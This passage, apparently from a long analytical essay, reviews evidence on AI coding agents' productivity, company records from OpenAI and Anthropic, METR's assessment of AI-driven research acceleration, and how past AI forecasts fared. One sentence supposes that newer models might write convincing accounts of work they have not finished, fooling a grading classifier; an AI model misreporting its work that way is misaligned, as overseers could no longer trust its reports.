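A later trial, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), measured understanding as well as speed. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, and compared an agent that edited the students' code directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

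All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of their starting code, these students did worse than the others. If an engineer used an agent to build the split-invoice feature, the company might get it sooner but have nobody who could quickly repair it when the agent failed.

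| Trial | Participants | Work | AI tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, published 2023 | Freelance programmers | One small, standard program | Code suggestions | 56% faster |
| Google, published 2024 | 96 company engineers | Complex company work | Three features, including completion | 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Ordinary work | Coding assistant | 26% more tasks completed |
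| Becker and colleagues | 16 experts on their own projects | Real issues | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time |
| METR, second trial | 57 experienced developers | Real issues | Tools from August 2025 onward, including agents | 18% and 4% less time, both uncertain |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | One small web game | Agent on GPT-4.1, compared with a chatbot | Faster, with less understanding |

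*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* attributes the difference between the Copilot trial and METR's first trial to task complexity. Experience is also a plausible cause, because an expert on a large project has years of private knowledge that the tool lacks, and a freelancer writing a standard program doesn't. *One Developer Is All You Need* cites a review of 39 studies that attributes the disagreement to the type of task, the developer's experience and their knowledge of the codebase. Because the trials differ in all three at once, they can't show how much each one matters.

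*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the Copilot trial and Cui's experiments tested only code completion or chat. The developers in METR's first trial had more capable tools and still slowed down, so the tasks and the people must account for most of the difference between that trial's result and the earlier ones. METR's two trials are a better comparison of tool generations, because ten developers took part in both. Their results improved, as one would expect from better tools, but they also changed which tasks they submitted, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

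Researchers also measure different things. In their systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 productivity-related measures; a typical study uses five. They conclude that AI assistants can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't justify a simple conclusion for every context.

### Old tools in new papers

Balepur and colleagues published their study in July 2026, but their agent ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. METR's maintainer study came out in March 2026, and its newest model was from September 2025. If time horizons double every four months, tools tested a year before publication have about an eighth of the time horizon of those available at publication.

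Some results should last longer than others. If developers lost time because the AI's suggestions were unreliable, a more reliable model should reduce the problem without any change in how they work. If they lost time because the tool had no access to decisions their team had made in conversation, a stronger model won't help much until it can find that information. The loss of understanding in Balepur's study might get worse with better agents, because they leave the user less to write. It might also shrink if agents write simpler code, since students understood their code better when the agent did so.

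The 19% slowdown therefore describes the tools of early 2025, but later trials haven't ruled out a slowdown for experts on large projects. The second trial's intervals include a small slowdown, and none of these trials tested the models of November 2026.

### What users believe about their own speed

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, which would mean a 67% reduction in time, while the second trial measured reductions of 18% and 4%. The difference isn't necessarily all error, because the two groups did different work and the survey may have included enthusiasts like those who refused to join the trial.

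Part of it comes from what people do with faster tools. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer without AI but isn't very important. The researcher saved time on the dashboard, but might never have built it by hand. When METR asked about the value of people's work instead of their speed, the median answers fell to between 1.4 and 2 times.

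METR has some evidence that even these answers are too high. Its own staff, who knew that beliefs and measurements had differed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. The sample may also be unusual, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

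Developers can't easily notice this kind of error from experience, because they almost never do the same task both with and without AI. Working with AI can also be easier without being faster. Some developers in METR's first trial said it took less effort, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. The students in Balepur's study preferred agents even though they reported understanding their code less well. The developers who refused to work without AI for $50 an hour gave up money, which is stronger evidence than a survey answer, but they may have done so for ease as well as speed.

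A company could avoid relying on impressions by randomly choosing which of its tasks are done with AI, but it would need a lot of tasks. METR's first trial had 246 tasks and a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide, and a quarter as many tasks would roughly double that width. To check whether a particular limitation has gone, the company could get an answer sooner by counting something its reviewers already decide, such as how often they accept an agent's change to the billing system without a person having to fix it.

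## Records from real workplaces

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often agents finish real work for their research staff, and Anthropic let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks. These records cover newer tools than the trials do, and the requests come from people who need the results. But the work isn't assigned at random, because staff choose what to give the agents, and the companies decide what to publish.

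### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others relayed in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication and analysis are broad categories, while most other rows are specific jobs.

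| Work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

This order doesn't fit the argument that AI will master testable work first. A program can check whether new serving code gives the same answers faster, but it can't easily check whether a message to colleagues is clear. The comparison isn't a fair test, because the jobs may differ in length and difficulty, and a decent message may be counted as a success more easily than faulty code. Still, a company shouldn't assume that its agents will be most reliable where its tests are best.

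The agents also used a lot of computing. At list prices, the median researcher's usage in October cost $2,400 a day, 62% more than in September. At that rate, an outside customer would spend about $50,000 per researcher in a month of 21 working days. Some of the rise in success may come from this spending, since more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October. A smaller firm could therefore get worse results from the same model if it spent less on usage.

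TechRadar reports that OpenAI's staff still see weaknesses in their AI agents' research judgment, software quality and planning of experiments, and that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes where researchers recalled getting the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas for both models. These accounts rely on a few people's memories, but few other before-and-after comparisons exist for a judgment task.

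### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI explained its basic method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). An "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines records of the agents' work, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. According to Naam, OpenAI has since updated the method, so some of these details may not apply to the November figures.

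Leaving out uncertain cases can skew a reported success rate a lot. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. Counting only the clear cases gives a rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If researchers tend to abandon a session without comment when the agent is getting nowhere, most of the uncertain cases are failures and the reported rate is too high.

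The classifier can also make mistakes. The Qwen team's grading agent, which had a similar job, often chose a version as best that wasn't the best on the project's real tests. A constant error rate would affect the level more than the trend. But if newer models write more convincing accounts of work they haven't finished, the classifier may make more mistakes over time.

Success rates also depend on whether they include tasks completed with human help. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The November figures count only unaided successes, so they are more useful to a company that wants an agent to work without help. A company that doesn't mind answering a question or two could expect a higher success rate.

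### When staff change what they delegate

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. For example, if agents always completed 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving-code jobs, their overall success rate would be 25% when researchers delegated only serving code, and 47% when monitoring made up 40% of the delegated work. That 22-point increase is almost as large as the reported rise for tasks of two to four hours.

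There are signs of a shift in this direction. According to OpenAI's September report, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January. By August they were doing more of everything, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, which had the highest success rates in the table. OpenAI measured these shares by the amount of text the agents produced, so they don't show how the number of tasks changed.

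The bias can also make the reported improvement too small. Researchers were also delegating longer and more high-level tasks, and a person who has learned to trust an agent will probably give it harder problems. Sorting tasks by length corrects for some of this, but a three-hour job can be routine or very difficult. So the true improvement could be smaller or larger than reported.

One solution is to give every new model the same tasks. Epoch AI has assembled a set from its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The grading rubric gives credit for partly correct work, so a model can earn this score without finishing two thirds of the tasks. AI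 failed every task in an earlier attempt by their colleague Anson Ho, but the two results can't be compared directly. If Epoch AI repeats the new test in a year, it will have a trend that changes in delegation can't distort.

### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

Naam uses company data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the best-known forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The Google DeepMind data, published with its Gemini Argon model, cover only one period. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

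For comparison, Naam estimates what the benchmarks would predict. METR has no reliable horizons for the newest models, so he uses a rule of thumb based on older ones, that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This predicts roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long.

He blames the way benchmarks select tasks, which leaves out work that a program can't grade. Lee adds that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks, and that the goal can change during the work.

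OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check of Naam's 16-minute figure. If each band is represented by its midpoint on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve like METR's, fitted to the October results, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, because Naam's figure includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. The result also depends on the choice of curve. Ord's half-life model, applied to each band separately, gives an 80% horizon of 50 to 70 minutes, which is several times longer but still far short of nine hours.

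### Whose minutes, and which requests

Some of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI base their time estimates on different people. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and found that on a few of its own repairs they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the system, a task it rates at one hour would take several hours by METR's measure. Dividing by 5 to 18 would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2 and 7, and the 41-fold gap to between 2 and 8. Naam acknowledges this difference but puts it at tenfold at most, which is too little to explain the whole gap. It is unclear whose speed OpenAI's estimates assume, and METR's ratio comes from very few tasks, so a forecaster can't say how much of the gap would remain.

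Impossible requests can make an 80% horizon much shorter. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve fitted to OpenAI's October results, that makes the 80% horizon just over a third as long. If more than one request in five were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Naam is right to adjust for this when he compares workplaces with benchmarks, which are meant to exclude faulty tasks. The unadjusted figure is probably better for a manager, because vague requests are part of the job and an agent that recognises one and asks about it is more useful than one that guesses.

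The true gap could also be larger than it looks because of how tasks are chosen. If researchers do the work themselves when they expect agents to get it wrong, the company's records make agents look more capable than they are, and the horizon for all its work would be shorter than 16 minutes.

The benchmark figure is still a poor guide to unsupervised work. Even if differences in how task time is measured explain most of the gap, the company with the old billing system cares how long tasks would take its own engineers. An agent that reliably does what would take them fifteen minutes is still useful, but the company can't rely on it to work alone for a day.

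### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's claim about growth is more important for a forecast. He writes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. If he is right, benchmarks overstate both what agents can do and how fast they are improving.

The November report's figures give mixed support. In March, agents completed only 23% of tasks that would take two to four hours. In October, they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. So at success rates of about a third or less, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months, whichever curve is used.

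Fitting the logistic curve to March as well gives these estimates:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the agents improved only slightly more slowly than METR's trend since 2023, in which the length of tasks agents can complete doubles in a little over four months. At an 80% success rate, they barely improved. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so closing it would take about two years at the pace measured for 50% success and about eight years at the pace for 80%.

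The 80% estimates are sensitive to small changes in the data, though, because they extend a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of several minutes. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed. Naam used a longer, more detailed series, so his estimate may be steadier. June to October is also only long enough for about one doubling on METR's trend, and it was an unusual period. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its research systems and teams had to change how they worked, which could have made the agents' jobs harder.

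In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Hanania cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had argued that exponential growth on METR's chart and Epoch's index points to very short timelines. The company data support Hanania on the current level of ability. On the rate of progress, they are consistent with fast gains in what agents can do about half the time and slow gains in what they can do reliably. Self-driving cars showed the same pattern for years. We would learn much more about this from another six months of records than from further argument over the current ones, especially if OpenAI published separate trends for each kind of work.

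### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Records of finished tasks don't show whether agents make a whole organisation faster. METR tried to find out at Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes the resulting report at length, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys, counts of code, and about 15 interviews.

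METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The 1.9 figure includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Without the newest models, Anthropic had reported 1.7 times.

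METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, though it describes this share as very uncertain. On a simple reading, if progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. People were still doing the research, mainly with AI as an assistant.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the removals by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, but he accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how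 much AI was helping. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to welcome a report of fast progress, but METR reached its own conclusions and disclosed how much was missing.

Ord has questioned the 1.9 figure. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, explains that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. If the analysis allows for that jump, the trend is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was the only evidence Anthropic left in, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR did say that the withheld evidence made it take the figure more seriously. That is a good reason to give METR's judgment some weight, but it can't settle the disagreement for anyone who hasn't seen the evidence.

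Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' progress than with its own past, and METR notes that its earlier growth may have been unusually slow. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced. OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. Its version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's measurements since late 2024. The two versions use different benchmarks, and Epoch AI's doesn't record OpenAI's earlier speed, so we can't tell from them how much OpenAI accelerated. But they make it risky to assume that every leading company has doubled its pace.

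### AI help or larger budgets

Companies have also been spending far more on research, which may also explain their faster progress. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from putting in money and other resources faster. The analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

METR says it is confident that training compute wasn't growing any faster than before, so training compute alone can't explain why progress sped up. Companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR thought that factors like these may have started the acceleration in late 2025 but couldn't explain why it lasted.

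The two accounts overlap because some of the extra spending pays for AI agents. If a company doubles its budget for agents and its research speeds up, analysts can credit either the budget or AI. Separating the two would require knowing how fast the same staff would have worked with the same money but no agents. The internal data may be better evidence of this than anything public, but Anthropic removed most of it.

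The forecast depends on what caused the acceleration. If spending is responsible, progress should slow when investors stop increasing it. If AI is responsible, better models could speed up the work on their successors, and progress could accelerate further. METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

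The report also bears on Ord's earlier argument that reinforcement learning would become too expensive to sustain the pace of progress. On Anthropic's index, the company's progress sped up during the first year after he made that argument. But the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to grade, so a doubling there would be much stronger evidence that agents will pass more tests than that they will design software that is easy to maintain.

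### More code and more research

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. This is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

A simple model shows how eight times the code can mean much less than eight times the research. Suppose that

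research output = (code)^a × (everything else)^(1 − a)

and that *a* is one third. Eight times the code, with everything else unchanged, doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. The rest of the extra code does little good while researchers still have to choose ideas and wait for experiments.

Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. SlopCodeBench found that agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code in human-maintained projects, but this figure can't directly correct for padding because it measures wasteful lines rather than total length. If half of the new code at Anthropic were padding, the useful increase would be fourfold and the gain in this model would fall from 2 times to about 1.6. Counts of code are most informative alongside counts of things people wanted, such as features that customers use or experiments that changed a decision.

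Staff estimates are higher still. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample and the wording of the questions.

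The trend in such answers may be wrong, as well as the level. In METR's wider survey, technical workers thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. If everyone exaggerated by the same proportion each year, the growth would still be right. But METR asked about both years in 2026, so the 2025 figure relies on memory. People who have since become enthusiastic about AI may remember the old tools as worse than they seemed at the time, which would make the growth look too fast.

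### What one finished project proves

Companies also publicise individual successes. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said by late 2025 that Claude could work for more than 30 hours without help and build an entire Slack-style app. A more recent example is the team of agents that moved one of Anthropic's production services from Python to Rust.

Such reports show that an agent can do the job at least once, but not how often, because nobody outside the company knows how many attempts failed. An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If the company also tries many different projects and describes only the best result, a striking success becomes even more likely.

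SWE-Marathon, whose large projects include an imitation of Slack, provides the missing count of failures. No agent succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts, even though some agents used newer models than the one in Anthropic's report.

Moving a program to another language is also easier to specify than most large projects, because there is an old program to copy. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The split-invoice feature has no old version. A company that learns of a successful migration should therefore raise its estimate of how well the agent would handle its own migrations much more than its estimate for new features. To learn how dependable the agent is at either, the company would need to know about every attempt, including what it cost, how much people helped, and whether the software still worked months later.

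## How earlier forecasts turned out

Enough predictions about AI coding tools have reached their target dates to compare them with what happened. Most forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were off by less than 20 percentage points. Forecasters did worse on practical effects, such as how much AI companies would earn or how much AI would speed up research, with some forecasts too high and others too low.

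### Predicting a score in two steps

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted the best agents' scores on three benchmarks for January 2026. They first predicted general ability from the date, and then predicted each score from general ability. Their measure of ability was the Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The two steps are

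Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

where σ is the logistic function and the other letters are constants fitted to past results. Suppose the best model has a rating of 1,300 and a score of 50%, ratings rise by 100 points a year, and *e* is 0.02. The predicted score is 88% after one year and 98% after two, so the same gain in rating adds less as the score approaches 100%.

Forecasting Elo ratings first, then using them to predict benchmark scores, is useful because nearly every leading model has a rating, while a new benchmark may have only a few results. Pimpale and colleagues tested this method on 38 models and six older benchmarks. Predicting scores directly from the date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points, and using Elo reduced this to 9.5. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the test provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year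 ahead.

They forecast SWE-bench Verified scores separately for a simple harness and for the best public one, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best one. They predicted 54% for the simple harness and 87% for the best. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about six points below the higher forecast. Zhou and colleagues reported 74.4% for the same model in another harness, so the lower forecast was probably much too low.

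The other two forecasts were also too low. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking contests, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 66% and the best agent reached 82%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and gives human experts a score of 1, they predicted 0.73 and the actual score was 1.13, though that score covered only five of the seven tasks. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for reasoning models.

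All three forecasts used the same predicted rating, so an error in that rating would have pushed them all in the same direction. The errors in opposite directions must therefore come partly from the benchmarks. Few people had tried to build good harnesses for Cybench by early 2025, which left room for easy gains. SWE-bench Verified was already close to its ceiling, and OpenAI's audit later found faults in at least 16% of its tasks.

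### What 421 people expected

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked 421 people to forecast the same three scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median answers as 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. The median was almost exactly right for RE-Bench, and the errors on the other two were nearly the same as the formula's.

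Some respondents expected a low published score on Cybench because they thought companies wouldn't want to advertise their models' hacking skills. Forecasting a benchmark record therefore partly means predicting what companies will choose to report.

Over this year, a forecast of no change would have been much less accurate than extrapolating the upward trends, except on SWE-bench Verified, where there was little room left to improve. The record there was already 71.7%, so forecasting no change would have been off by 9 points, only slightly worse than the survey's 7. On Cybench it would have been off by 47 points, compared with the survey's 20. It would also have missed AI overtaking the experts on RE-Bench.

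### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story in which coding agents speed up AI research so much that AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing people during 2027. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score actually reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

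AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts comparisons of predictions with outcomes into a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, but the figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging by category gives 0.58 to 0.66. The individual predictions have a higher mean (0.75) and median (0.84), partly because seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

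The time horizon forecast is even harder to grade. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the project's published graph, which contained an error. Critics can fairly judge the project by its graph, though the comparison with the model's trajectory is a better test of the model.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, was more favourable. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The scenario came out in early April, so about five months of predicted progress took about six months, or 0.83 times the predicted pace. But the review described these as the easiest predictions to verify.

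A scenario is also more detailed than an ordinary forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explains that adding detail makes a story less likely to be true but gives people specific hypotheses to examine. If a story had ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be about 11%. So it is fairer to judge AI 2027 by the overall pace of progress it predicted than by whether every event happened.

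### A forecast withdrawn after 50 days

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 people in the survey. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her estimate was a little higher because growth might have sped up.

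She called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on 5 March. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, already half of what she had predicted for the end of the year, ten months away. She didn't take the estimate literally because its uncertainty interval was wide, but the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. Getting from Opus 4.6's horizon to 100 hours would take just over three doublings, or one every three and a half months.

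Cotra's January forecast was probably too low, but we may never be able to confirm that, because METR's old task suite can't reliably measure a time horizon as long as 24 hours.

### Testing an old trend on newer models

A backtest can show whether Cotra's kind of error would have been common. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, ran one in three steps:

1. They took METR's 50% horizons for leading models released before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code.
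2. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons and extended it.
3. They compared the line with the horizons of eight leading models released later.

All eight models had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median was 3.6 times the prediction. If the line predicted one hour, a typical model would have reached 3 hours 36 minutes. At the 129-day doubling time that Malo and colleagues found for models since 2023, that gap is about eight months of progress.

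The eight misses aren't independent, because a line that rises too slowly will leave every later model above it. The test also used METR's revised estimates from 2026, which a forecaster in February 2025 wouldn't have had, so part of the gap may come from the switch to a larger task suite.

Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on their capability index, and the forecast again underestimated progress, but by less. Both tests cover the arrival of reasoning models, when progress sped up. They show that trend forecasts can miss an acceleration, but not how well they would do if progress slowed down.

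### Revenue, code and research speed

Respondents to the AI Digest survey were unusually confident about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that with the correct figure and the threefold growth that bolder respondents expected, the forecast would still have been only $19.2 billion.

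Predictions about how much code AI will write are harder to judge. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This almost certainly didn't happen across the software industry as a whole. That autumn, Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic, but critics disputed this.

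The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. Suppose a team adds 1,000 lines to its product, 600 of them written by AI, and its AI agents also write 4,000 lines of temporary scripts. AI has written 60% of the code the team kept and 92% of all the code. Neither figure measures how much of the team's work AI did, because somebody still had to decide what to build and check the result.

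Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research went from too high to too low within a year. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the speed-up was behind its scenario, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, someone defending the project's grades explained that the 17% score on this item measured the pace of progress, not the size of the speed-up, and was so low mainly because of the revised estimate.

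By November, the speed-up in AI progress due to AI seemed to be ahead of schedule. METR had concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months earlier than in AI 2027. Less than three months before their update, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

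According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

These were large errors if METR's central estimate is right. But if the total speed-up was only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's 80% share of it would be about 1.24 times, and Greenblatt would have been correct.

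### Which forecasters erred which way

| Forecast made | Forecaster and method | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey, median of 421 people | SWE-bench Verified at 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too high |
| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Cybench at 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% | Too low |
| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Three companies' revenue at $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
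| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, two-step trend | SWE-bench Verified at 87% in January 2026 | 80.9% | Too high |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | Cybench at 66% in January 2026 | 82% | Too low |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | RE-Bench at 0.73 in January 2026 | 1.13 on five of seven tasks | Too low |
| March 2025 | Amodei, company insider | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Almost certainly false for the industry, disputed for Anthropic | Too high |
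| April 2025 | AI 2027, scenario | SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| April 2025 | AI 2027, scenario | OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| January 2026 | Cotra, trend plus judgment | 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Withdrawn in March | Probably too low |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project, model | Under a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November | METR's estimate implies 1.7 times | Too low if METR is right |

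Trend extrapolation usually gave forecasts that were too low, as expected when growth is accelerating. Its forecasts were too high for benchmarks where scores were already close to the maximum. Overall, the survey was about as accurate as the two-step formula. It was more accurate on RE-Bench, perhaps because its respondents could account for reasoning models, which the formula had no way to include.

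AI 2027 predicted faster progress on coding benchmarks in 2025 than actually occurred. Its writers then expected slower progress, but the evidence of late 2026 pointed to faster progress than they expected. Their forecasts have changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. After METR's November report, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Since one report can move an expert's date by about three years, both the old and new dates should have wide error bars.

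Insiders are the hardest group to assess, because they see unreleased models before anyone else but their companies benefit from high expectations. thezvi argues that METR's result should not have surprised anyone, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. But someone who trusted insiders in March 2025 would have expected AI to be writing nearly all code by the following spring.

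The table contains far fewer independent tests than rows, because reasoning models affected most of the 2025 results and three rows concern SWE-bench Verified. Cotra ranked high in one survey but soon got a forecast wrong, which shows how little we can infer about skill from a short record.

### Vague wording and selective memory

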